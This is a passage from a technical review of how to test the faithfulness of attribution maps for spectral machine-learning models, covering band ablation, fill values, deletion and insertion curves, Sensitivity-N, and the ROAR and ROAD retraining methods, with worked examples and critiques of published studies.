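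Filling the window with the dataset's average spectrum has the drawback that it changes some samples much more than others. In the celery study, the seven levels were equally common and averaged 22% adulteration. If the chlorophyll signal grows steadily with the share of adulterant, the fill makes the window look like that of a dish with 22% adulterant. This is a large change for pure celery and a small one for a dish at the 20% level. The test therefore measures how much the model relies on differences from the average, mostly in samples where those differences are large.

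Replacing a spectral region with the same region from another class shows whether the model responds to the differences between the two classes there. This is useful when the classes are healthy and diseased tissue, but it does not show what the model would do without any signal in that region.

A fill can also look like evidence for a class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this in time series, not spectra, in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. On four datasets, the same fill strongly disrupted predictions of some classes but barely affected others, and the fills that worked best overall often had the largest differences between classes. They suggest that the classifiers had learned to associate certain fill values with certain classes. Overwriting an important stretch with a value associated with the predicted class could even strengthen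 the prediction.

The same would probably happen with spectra where one class lacks a substance. If a network separates samples with DNA from samples without it, replacing the DNA peaks with a flat line should weaken a prediction of "DNA" but leave "no DNA" unchanged, although the network may rely on those channels for both. Reporting the change separately for each class at least shows this difference.

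Altering a spectral region instead of removing it avoids leaving abrupt edges in the spectrum. *Rapid, antibiotic incubation-free determination of tuberculosis drug resistance* altered the intensity around each wavenumber in turn with a Voigt curve, which has the smooth shape of a real spectral peak. Accuracy fell most near 1295, 1437 and 1660 cm⁻¹. However, this method measures how sensitive the model is to a change in a region, which may not show whether it normally uses that region. A new peak might strongly affect the model's output even in a region that it normally ignores because the region is always empty.

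### Masking before or after preprocessing

Standard normal variate scaling depends on the mean $\bar{x}$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the whole spectrum. If the experimenter masks a zone before this step, both numbers change, to $\bar{x}'$ and $s'$. A channel outside the zone then changes from its old scaled value $\tilde{x}_i$ to

$$\tilde{x}'_i = \frac{s}{s'}\,\tilde{x}_i + \frac{\bar{x} - \bar{x}'}{s'}$$

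A made-up spectrum shows how large the effect can be. It has 1,000 channels: 50 with a height of 10 (peak A), 50 with a height of 5 (peak B) and 900 at zero. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 2.38, so scaling puts peak B at 1.78. Setting peak A to zero before scaling lowers the mean to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 1.09, which puts peak B at 4.36. The input to a network that uses only peak B would more than double, and the test would wrongly indicate that the network uses peak A.

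Masking after scaling leaves the other channels unchanged, but scaling gives every spectrum a mean of zero, so filling with zero is the same as filling with the spectrum's mean, as Blake and colleagues note about their own data. In the made-up spectrum, the background now lies at −0.31, so replacing peak A with zeros leaves a low plateau, and filling an empty stretch with zeros creates a bump.

Masking after scaling also does not remove every trace of peak A. The background lies at −0.31 because peak A raised the mean and standard deviation used for scaling. Without the peak, the background would have been at −0.23. A network could in principle use this difference to detect the removed peak.

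The choice between masking before and after scaling depends on whether scaling counts as part of the model. Masking the raw spectrum tests the whole chain from instrument to prediction, including the scaling, whereas masking the scaled spectrum tests the network alone. Studies that mask at different stages can get different results for the same network and spectral region.

Derivatives turn the edges of a gap into features. Suppose that a peak of height $h$, with a standard deviation of ten channels, stands on a background that is also $h$ high. Setting the zone to zero makes the signal drop by $h$ at each edge. A first-derivative Savitzky–Golay filter with a quadratic fit over $2m+1$ channels turns this drop into a spike of size

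$$\frac{3h}{2(2m+1)}$$

which for an 11-channel window is $0.14h$. The steepest slope of the real peak is only about $0.06h$. The network thus receives two false features, each ten channels wide and more than twice as strong as anything the peak produced. A linear join avoids the drop, but its kinks still show up in a second derivative.

Masking after differentiation distorts the spectrum less if the zone is well chosen. Setting the first derivative to zero corresponds to making the spectrum flat across the zone. If the zone runs from one valley to another of equal height, this replaces the peak between them with a level line. If it covers only the rising flank, the masked derivative is that of a spectrum in which everything beyond the zone has dropped by the height of the peak.

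### Zone width and collinearity

Neighbouring channels can be very strongly collinear. *Ensemble Hyperspectral Band Selection for Detecting Nitrogen Status in Grape Leaves* (2020) merged adjacent wavelengths whose correlation exceeded 0.99, which reduced 1,339 wavelengths to 51 windows. Removing one wavelength from such a window removes almost no information.

How much the output of a fixed model changes depends on how training spread the weights. Take a linear model and a band of $m$ channels that all carry the same deviation $u$ from their average. The model's output is $\theta u$, and any set of weights that adds up to $\theta$ produces it. If the weights are equal, replacing $k$ of the channels with their average changes the output by

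$$\frac{k}{m}\,\theta u$$

Removing one channel from a band of 40 would reduce the band's effect by 2.5%, and removing ten would reduce it by 25%. An experimenter who removed only one channel at a time might conclude that the model ignores the band.

Unequal weights can produce the opposite error. If one channel has the weight $10\theta$, its neighbour $-9\theta$ and the rest zero, the model still outputs $\theta u$, but removing the first channel alone changes the output by $10\theta u$, ten times the effect of removing the whole band. Contreras and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they applied channel-by-channel SHAP to the Raman spectrum of a sesame oil. The channel at 1661 cm⁻¹ received one of the largest positive scores, and its neighbours at 1658 and 1664 cm⁻¹ received the two most negative scores. Sampling error in SHAP could also have contributed.

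Wider zones solve this problem but locate the effect less precisely. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for brain recordings, where too wide a window hides local patterns and too narrow a window fails to disturb features spread over time. Passos warns that the window size can determine the result and asks authors to report how the result varies with it. In the linear model with equal weights, the loss grows steadily with the width of the zone until the zone covers the band, and then stops growing, which a measurement at a single width would not show.

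Even removing a whole band may leave its information elsewhere in the spectrum. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Randomly Masked Spectra Helps DNNs Identify Discriminant Wavenumbers*, point out that every part of an infrared spectrum is related to the others, so inferring a missing part from the rest is possible, though very difficult. *ChemoMAE* (2026), a study of historical wood, trained its network to predict hidden near-infrared bands from the rest.

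The effect of ablation depends on whether the tested model learned to use this redundant information. A fixed model that uses only one band will fail without it, even if another model could make the prediction from the remaining bands. If the model's weights are spread over several bands, removing any one of them will reduce performance only slightly, so tests that remove one band at a time understate the model's reliance on the whole set. Where a chemist can list the known bands of a substance, a simple remedy is to remove them all together.

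### A frequency-band study of machine sounds

Most studies of spectral models test one or two maps, but Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, compared four attribution methods. They used recordings of 14 types of machine, with 1,000 training clips and 200 test clips for each. The network learns only from normal sounds. It converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the clip's anomaly score is the distance between that list and the lists for normal clips. The network's main input is a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Buck and colleagues divided the range up to 8,000 Hz into five bands of 1,600 Hz and removed each band by setting it to zero.

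They used the bands in two ways. In the first experiment, they removed a band from both the training and the test data and trained a new model. They measured how well it detected faults by the AUC, the probability that a random faulty clip gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. The development and evaluation sets contain different machines.

| Band removed | AUC, development set | AUC, evaluation set |
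|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 0–1,600 Hz | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| 4,800–6,400 Hz | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | 76.8% | 69.0% |

Removing the lowest band did the most harm on the development set, but removing 4,800–6,400 Hz did slightly more on the evaluation set. Buck and colleagues' conclusion that the lowest band consistently contributes most is therefore true only of the development set. Removing the highest band improved results on one set and worsened them on the other. The effects varied even more between individual machines. Results for fans and bearings got much worse without the lowest band, while results for valves improved considerably without 1,600–3,200 Hz.

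Each row describes a newly trained model, so these figures show where useful information lies, not what the original network used. *Efficient and accurate determination of the degree of substitution of cellulose acetate* ran a similar experiment, training infrared models on one range at a time. It included an apparently empty range, 2,000–2,500 cm⁻¹, as a control, and models trained on that range gave no reliable predictions, as expected.

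In the second experiment, Buck and colleagues tested the maps by setting one band of each clip to zero at test time and recording the absolute change in the network's output. They ranked the bands by this change to get a reference ranking, and also by each map's average score within the band. They then compared each map's ranking with the reference using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In their overview of the framework, they describe the reference ranking as coming from retrained models, but in the detailed method they compare one model's outputs for the original and masked clips, which is the relevant comparison for faithfulness.

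| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for a machine | Highest for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion had the highest correlation for nine of the 14 machines. But the test is itself a form of occlusion, with large bands in place of small patches, and Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives occlusion an advantage. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) makes the same point about faithfulness scores for time series. The result shows that removing small patches and removing large bands have similar effects on this network. Both methods fill the removed region with zeros, so if zero is a misleading fill for these spectrograms, both results are affected.

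The comparison among the other three methods is more informative, but it is coarse. With five bands, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{20}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a band's two ranks. If there are no ties, $\rho$ can only take steps of 0.1, and swapping two neighbouring bands in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers it to 0.9. Two random rankings of five bands agree at least that well about 4% of the time. Averaging over many clips reduces the noise, but clips of the same machine sound alike and do not count as independent tests. The average also uses a transformation that gives infinity for a perfect match, which five bands can easily produce, so it needs some cap or exclusion.

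The published p-values are inconclusive. For the band saw, a correlation of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000, while a correlation of 0.640 has a p-value of 0.120. This is hard to explain if both come from the same number of clips.

All four methods concentrated on low and middle frequencies, which are usually also the loudest. Setting a loud band to zero changes the input more than setting a quiet one to zero, so a map of each band's loudness might also have scored well. Testing such a map as a control would have taken little extra work. Without that control, a correlation of about 0.53 for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients could reflect either the network's reliance on certain bands or just how loud the machines were in those bands.

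### Fixing the prediction in advance: the shoulder test

Experimenters can keep changing which region they remove, how wide it is and what values replace it until a map passes the test. Passos suggests a prediction about the water band at 970 nm that limits this freedom. If a network estimates the sugar in fruit from a deformation of that band, its map should highlight the band's shoulders rather than its top, and removing the shoulders should make the estimates less accurate.

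The reason is geometric. Describe the band by a bell curve with height $A$, centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$:

$$W(\lambda) = A\,e^{-(\lambda-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A small shift of the centre and a small increase in width change the signal at wavelength $\lambda$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\lambda-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,W, \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{(\lambda-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3}\,W$$

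The effects of shifting and widening the band are both zero at its centre. The effect of a shift is greatest at a distance $\sigma$ from the centre, and that of widening at $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For a band 80 nm wide at half its height, $\sigma$ is about 34 nm, so a shift has its greatest effect near 936 and 1004 nm, and widening near 922 and 1018 nm.

Before the test, the researcher fixes the wavelength bounds of the shoulders, the width of the window to remove, the direction in which the error should change, and the smallest change that would count as support. Setting this minimum keeps a trivial rise in error from counting as support. A sensible way to set it is to remove random windows of the same width and use, for example, the rise in error that only 5% of them exceed.

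Removing the long-wavelength shoulder, around 1004–1018 nm, separates the two explanations better than removing the short-wavelength one. Sugar's own weak bands lie on the short-wavelength side, so a network that detected sugar directly would also perform worse without that region. Removing either shoulder does not distinguish the effect of sugar from that of temperature.

The values used to fill the removed region could determine the test's result. A bell curve is almost straight at its steepest point, so a linear join there barely changes the shoulder. For a 20 nm window, the join alters the signal by up to 4% of the band's height at the top but by only 0.2% at the steepest point. A test that used a linear join could therefore wrongly reject the shoulder hypothesis. The dataset's average spectrum is a better fill because it removes each fruit's deviation from the average shape.

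The shoulder test is still a proposal, but the celery study did something close to part of it. Gao and colleagues removed 944–958 nm, on the short-wavelength shoulder of the same water band, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points. They could not compare the shoulder with the top of the band because the usable data stopped at 958 nm. They also chose the window from the network's weights after training, so they had not specified a region or a minimum drop in accuracy in advance.

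## Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests an attribution map's whole ranking of spectral zones, while an ablation test checks only one or two regions picked from the map. The experimenter removes the zones one at a time, from the highest ranked to the lowest, without restoring any, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty spectrum and restores the zones in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion.

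*RISE* (2018), a paper on photographs, introduced the deletion and insertion curves under these names, as a test that does not rely on human judgement. The idea of deletion is older, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trace it to work from 2015 on black-and-white images.

### The procedure and a worked example

1. Divide the spectrum into $K$ zones and rank them by the map's scores.
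2. Choose a fill value.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked zone and record the output for the class under study.
4. Overwrite the next zone as well, and continue until none is left.
5. Plot the output against the fraction removed, and compute the area under the curve.
6. For insertion, start from a spectrum that consists only of fill and restore the zones in the same order.

If $f_k$ is the output after $k$ equal steps, the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines, gives

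$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

A faithful ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Suppose a model adds up the contributions of five zones, A to E, which are worth 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Each step removes or restores one zone, a fifth of the spectrum:

| Curve | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
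| Insertion, correct order | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Deletion, reverse order | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, reverse order | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 |

A random order gives an average area of 0.5 under both curves. Some studies combine the two areas. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which here gives 0.48 for the correct order, −0.48 for the reverse and 0 on average for a random one. In this model the two areas always add up to 1, because each zone adds on insertion exactly what it takes away on deletion. The second curve therefore adds information only when zones interact.

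### Redundant peaks

Take again the either-peak model, which needs only A or B, now with three irrelevant zones added. If the map ranks A and B first, removing A changes nothing and removing B brings the output down to 0, for a deletion area of 0.3. If the map puts an irrelevant zone between them, the drop comes one step later and the area is 0.5. The insertion area is 0.9 in both cases, because A alone lifts the output to 1. The table also covers a model that needs both peaks:

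| Order | Either peak: deletion | Either peak: insertion | Both peaks: deletion | Both peaks: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A, C, D, E, B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random (average) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When either peak is enough for the model, a map that ranks A at the top but not B gets the best possible insertion area. Its deletion area of 0.9 is worse than that of a random ranking, even though the model can rely on A. When the model needs both peaks, only the insertion area shows that B is missing from the top of the map. Researchers don't know in advance whether a network needs both peaks or can use either one, so a study needs both curves.

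Cumulative removal detects the either-peak model's reliance on its peaks, which single-zone ablation misses. But it cannot fix an occlusion map of that model, because the map's scores are all 0 and the order of removal is therefore random.

The areas also depend on the model. The best possible deletion area is 0.26 for the additive model, 0.3 for the either-peak model and 0.1 for the model that needs both, so a network with a smaller deletion area than another does not necessarily have a more faithful map.

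### A hyperspectral study with 20% steps

Haidar and Oramas (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, computed both curves on two standard hyperspectral images, a city scene in Pavia with 103 bands and farmland at Salinas with 204 bands. Two convolutional networks, Tri-CNN and HSI-CNN, classified the land cover at each pixel from a small patch around it. The attribution maps came from three methods: SHAP; RISE, which hides random sets of bands thousands of times; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs by fixed rules.

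For deletion, Haidar and Oramas replaced 20% of the bands at a time with their training-set means and recorded the network's confidence in the true class. For insertion, they started from zeros and restored 20% at a time. Confidence fell during deletion and rose during insertion, as expected, except that it partly recovered when the last fifth of the bands was deleted. They explain that mean values are close to the data the network was trained on. Just before the last deletion step, the input is four-fifths average spectrum and one-fifth real spectrum, a mixture that probably matches no real surface. After the last step, it is the average spectrum. The mixture, rather than missing information, therefore probably caused some of the earlier fall in confidence.

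Using two fills also makes the curves hard to combine. If both curves used the same fill, an insertion curve would pass through the same altered spectra as a curve that deletes the least relevant zones first, in reverse order. They share only the original spectrum when one uses means and the other uses zeros.

Haidar and Oramas plot the areas and give figures for a simpler measure, Average Drop. They multiply each spectrum by its map, which suppresses the low-scoring bands, and measure the percentage loss of confidence. Smaller is better:

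| Network and image | LRP | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-CNN, Pavia | 2.01% | 3.29% | 12.38% |
| Tri-CNN, Salinas | 26.57% | 7.08% | 15.02% |
| HSI-CNN, Pavia | 0.22% | 7.53% | 1.32% |
| HSI-CNN, Salinas | 1.80% | 4.98% | 0.25% |

Each method scores best at least once, and for Tri-CNN, LRP is best on one image and worst on the other. The measure is weak because a map that gives every band a score of 1 leaves the spectrum unchanged and so gets a perfect 0%.

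Haidar and Oramas then turned the confidence changes into an influence score for each band, kept the 30 highest-scoring bands and trained new networks on those alone. Tri-CNN lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, whichever method had ranked the bands. HSI-CNN lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points. These results are useful for building a cheaper camera but are poor evidence about the maps, because the new networks, like the retrained ones in the machine-sound study, show only where the information lies. Haidar and Oramas also did not try 30 random or evenly spaced bands, which might have done as well because neighbouring bands are so similar.

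### Eight datasets and seven comparisons

Ribeiro and colleagues used a form of deletion curve when they compared SMX with its rivals on eight sets of spectra. They plotted the size of the change in the output as they set the ranked zones to zero, so here a larger area means a more faithful ranking. Besides SHAP and VIP scores, they tested permutation importance, which shuffles one channel among the samples and measures how much worse the predictions become. A positive difference in the table favours the rival:

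| Model | Rival of SMX | Median difference in area | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | Permutation importance | −0.006 | 0.742 |
| PLS | SHAP | −0.039 | 0.057 |
| PLS | VIP | 0.001 | 0.844 |
| Support vector machine | Permutation importance | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| Support vector machine | SHAP | −0.079 | 0.195 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Permutation importance | 0.053 | 0.078 |
| Multilayer perceptron | SHAP | 0.102 | 0.009 |

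Six of the seven comparisons show no detectable difference, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that SMX is competitive. But with only eight datasets, their test has little power to detect a difference. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the eight differences by size and adds up the ranks in favor of each method. Its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, which requires one method to win on every dataset. For the p-value to be below 0.05, the better method can lose on one dataset only if that difference is among the three smallest, and on two only if those differences are the two smallest.

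If one method were better on 80% of all datasets, and the size of a difference were unrelated to which method wins, the test would detect that method's advantage only about 30% of the time. One method could therefore be substantially better even when the test finds no detectable difference.

The one positive result also calls for caution. Its p-value of 0.009 suggests that SHAP did better on all eight datasets, the strongest result the design allows. But a standard correction for seven comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.05/7, or 0.0071. Eight datasets cannot produce a p-value that small, so no outcome could have passed.

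SMX computes its scores by overwriting whole zones with each channel's median, much as the test does, and this should help it. But SMX also divides each score by the zone's width, while the test counts every zone as one step, whatever its width. SMX may therefore rank a wide zone with a large total effect too low, which could explain part of SHAP's lead.

Some studies test a single deletion step instead of tracing a full curve. Ahmad, Ullah and Kim (2026), in *An Explainable Transfer Learning Framework Based on Acoustic Spectral Portraits*, detect pipeline leaks from how the sound spectrum changes over a one-second recording. Replacing the 10% of the input that Grad-CAM scored highest with training-set medians lowered the predicted probability from 0.936 to 0.580. Replacing the lowest-scoring 10% lowered it only to 0.900. The difference is large, but it comes from one recording, and Ahmad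 and colleagues call the evidence illustrative.

### Sensitivity-N and infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Sensitivity-N, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2018, also tests their sizes. The experimenter draws many random sets $S$ of $N$ zones, overwrites each set at once, and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the map's scores $a_m$ in the set:

$$\rho_N = \operatorname{corr}_{|S|=N}\Bigl(\sum_{m \in S} a_m,\ \ f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow r})\Bigr)$$

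In the additive example, a map with scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the best possible deletion area because its order is right. Its Sensitivity-N is 0.95 for every $N$ from 1 to 4. It would reach 1 only if the differences between the scores were in the right proportions, as they are for 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1.

Redundancy makes the correlation depend on $N$, the number of zones removed together. For the either-peak model, SHAP assigns ½ each to peaks A and B and 0 to the other zones. With $N = 1$, no removal changes the output, so the correlation is undefined. It is 0.67 for $N = 2$, 0.87 for $N = 3$ and 1 for $N = 4$. A study that reported only one value of $N$ could therefore reach very different verdicts on the same map, depending on the value it chose.

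An advantage of this test over deletion curves is that it compares every attribution method on the same altered spectra. In a deletion curve, each method's ranking produces different altered spectra, and one method may score better only because its gaps make the spectra less like the network's training data.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a stricter relative called infidelity. If $I$ is the change made to the spectrum and $\phi$ holds the map's score per unit of signal in each channel, then

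$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Doubling all the scores leaves Sensitivity-N unchanged but generally alters infidelity, which measures the squared error of the predicted change in the model's output. Both measures still depend on which changes the experimenter makes to the input.

### Dependence on the fill value and the step size

Different fill values leave different artefacts, so the choice of fill can change how attribution methods rank. The clearest evidence comes from images. In a study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the same two methods always had the best deletion scores, but which came first depended on the fill. On small colour photographs, Tomsett and colleagues found that gradient times input ranked first when they replaced pixels with the dataset mean, and SHAP ranked first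 when they used random colours.

One control is to repeat the curves with several fills and check whether the ranking of the methods stays the same. If the best method changes with the fill, the test has not established which method is best. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) ran this control on two sets of multi-band satellite images, removing individual bands at individual places. Its proposed method had the best deletion and insertion areas with both channel means and zeros. For spectra, the fills must actually differ. If each channel has been centred on its training-set mean, filling with zero is the same as filling with the mean.

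Step size matters because a coarse step hides how the map ranks the bands within it. If a network uses just one of 100 bands, then with steps of 1%, a map that ranks this band first has a deletion area of 0.005, and a map that ranks it twentieth has 0.195. With steps of 20%, both maps have 0.1. No control recovers the lost detail, but finer steps require only more runs of the model. Finer steps matter most at the start, since *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine the deletion and insertion areas.

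That paper and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), both on photographs, prefer deletion to insertion for a related reason. The first steps of a deletion curve test inputs close to the real one, whereas an insertion curve starts from an artificial blank. For a spectrum, early deletion leaves a normal measurement with one gap, while early insertion produces a lone peak in an otherwise empty range. The argument is sound for the early steps, but dropping insertion would mean missing the second peak in a model that needs both. A compromise is to calculate both areas and report the first part of the deletion curve separately.

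### Would any ranking have done as well?

Removing almost anything from an input can lower the output, so the area under the curve means little without a comparison. Sarpong and Commey therefore plot the curve for a random ranking alongside the others. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* reports insertion scores for photographs in which a random ranking beat occlusion in three of four settings, for example by 0.233 to 0.154.

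Tomsett and colleagues averaged 100 random orderings for each photograph. In a spectrum, a random order of single channels cuts narrow notches throughout, which look far less natural than a few wide gaps. A fair random ranking therefore shuffles whole zones of the same widths as those in the map.

A map that only follows the strong features of the input can still beat a random ranking. Tomsett and colleagues therefore added an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using the network. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods. The spectral equivalent is to rank zones by peak height. An attribution method that cannot beat this ranking has not been shown to reveal anything about the network.

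### Curves that differ by class

An average over all spectra can hide a class on which the test fails. Baer and colleagues measured this on time series, not spectra, using the degradation score. This is the area when the least relevant points go first minus the area when the most relevant go first. They then subtracted half the gap between the two classes. If $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the mean scores of two equally large classes, the result is simply the lower of the two:

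$$\frac{D_0 + D_1}{2} - \frac{|D_0 - D_1|}{2} = \min(D_0, D_1)$$

For one network on the FordA dataset, with occlusion maps and zeros as the fill, the average score was 0.205 and the adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. A reader who saw only the average would have thought the maps were moderately faithful for both classes.

A low score for one class may mean poor maps or a poor test. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) investigates which is the case, using eight artificial datasets where the location of the useful feature is known. Both classes contained the same shape, such as a pulse or a wave, but in one class it was twice as strong or twice as long. The maps located the feature better in that class on seven of the eight datasets, but the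 degradation score was higher for the other class on six. Across datasets and classes, the correlation between localisation and degradation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

The disagreement does not prove the degradation score wrong, because the location score assumes that a good map covers the whole feature. As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, a network may detect a step in the signal from its edge alone. A map that marked only the edge would then be faithful but score badly on location. Separate curves for each class require no extra computation and reveal a problem, but they do not identify its cause.

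### Unreliable scores for single maps

A chemist usually wants to know whether to trust the map of one particular spectrum. Tomsett and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind can answer that, using one network and 10,000 photographs. They treated each photograph as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measured the agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

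where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and many researchers regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that they found was 0.48. Even this owed something to the edge detector, which consistently ranked low. Among the four real attribution methods, the best agreement was 0.37 with the mean as fill and 0.28 with random colours.

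Different scores for the same maps also agreed poorly. The rank correlation between scores from deleting the most relevant pixels first and scores from deleting the least relevant first ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across the four methods. Tomsett and colleagues also calculated the equivalent of Sensitivity-N with $N = 1$, and its average was close to zero for every method. This is a weak test of a map because a single pixel, like a single channel of a broad band, seldom matters much by itself.

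Methods may truly differ in faithfulness from one input to the next, in which case low agreement is not a fault of the score. The study also covers only one network and one set of photographs, as Tomsett and colleagues stress, so the figures for spectra could be better or worse. Neither possibility justifies assuming that the method with the best average will give the best map for the next sample.

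Confidence intervals address only whether the difference between two average areas could be due to chance. They are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws test spectra at random with replacement, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If each sample has several spectra, the bootstrap should draw whole samples, because repeat measurements are not independent. With 10,000 photographs, the intervals around the averages were very narrow even though the rankings of individual maps were inconsistent. A narrow interval is therefore no reason to trust a single map, and a study should also show how the scores are distributed over spectra.

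### The same output by a different route

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises an objection that none of these controls answers. The curves record a network's output for an altered input, but not whether the network computes that output in the same way as it does for the original. If its usual peaks are deleted, a network might recognise a drug from a combination of weak bands that it doesn't use when the spectrum is complete. The deletion curve would stay high, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had never relied on the peaks. Detecting this switch requires measurements inside the network, because random rankings, extra fills and intervals all compare only outputs.

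## Retraining, fine-tuning and realistic fills

Ablation tests and deletion curves give a trained network spectra with gaps, but most networks are trained on spectra without them. To address this, ROAR trains a new network on inputs with gaps, F-Fidelity adapts the existing network to them, and ROAD makes the gaps harder to detect. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from photographs, so evidence from spectra is identified below.

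### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR for photographs. Applied to spectra, it has six steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test spectrum.
2. In each spectrum, replace the top-ranked 10% of channels with a fixed value, such as the mean.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training spectra.
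4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test spectra.
5. Repeat with several training seeds and with larger shares of the channels.
6. Repeat everything with a random ranking as a control.

The further accuracy falls, the better the map scores. The new network has trained on gaps, so they no longer surprise it.

Retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost when pixels are replaced. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs cut an existing network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. The photographs still contained most of the information, but the first network could no longer use it. After retraining, removing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones.

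ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different model from the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image attribution, therefore treats a ROAR score as a sign of which features matter in the dataset more than of which features one model uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model but argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative. If no network can match the original accuracy from the remaining channels, the original network must have used some of the missing ones. But if accuracy does not fall, the test can't show whether the original network used the removed channels, because the remaining ones may carry the same information.

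### Masks that reveal the class

Suppose drug A has a peak at one position, drug B has a peak at another, and a faithful map highlights both. ROAR overwrites the highlighted peak in every spectrum, so all spectra of A have a gap in one place and all spectra of B have one in the other. The new network can learn to recognise the drugs by their gaps, which keeps accuracy at 100% and gives the faithful map the worst possible score.

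Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that such leakage is severe in small colour photographs. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record which pixels were removed but not their values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

They describe the leak using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered input, then

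$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information about the class in the remaining values. The second term is the information about the class that leaks through the mask, and the third can cancel it. A constant fill makes the mask easy to read from $x'$, so the third term is close to zero and the leak remains.

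ROAR also favours smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps of photographs. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because ROAR removes compact areas when the map is blurred, whereas a sharp map leads it to remove scattered pixels whose neighbours remain. When they removed half of each bird photograph as random single pixels, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 28.2% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area.

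Neighbouring channels of a spectrum are also strongly correlated, so the same bias probably applies. A smooth Grad-CAM map could score higher than a jagged SHAP map just because it is smooth. Ranking whole zones instead of single channels would remove much of this advantage.

### ROAD: remove and debias

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to hide the mask. It has four steps:

1. Select the top-ranked share of the input, as in ROAR.
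2. Replace each removed value with a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all missing values together, and add a little noise.
3. Give the result to the original network, without retraining, and measure its accuracy.
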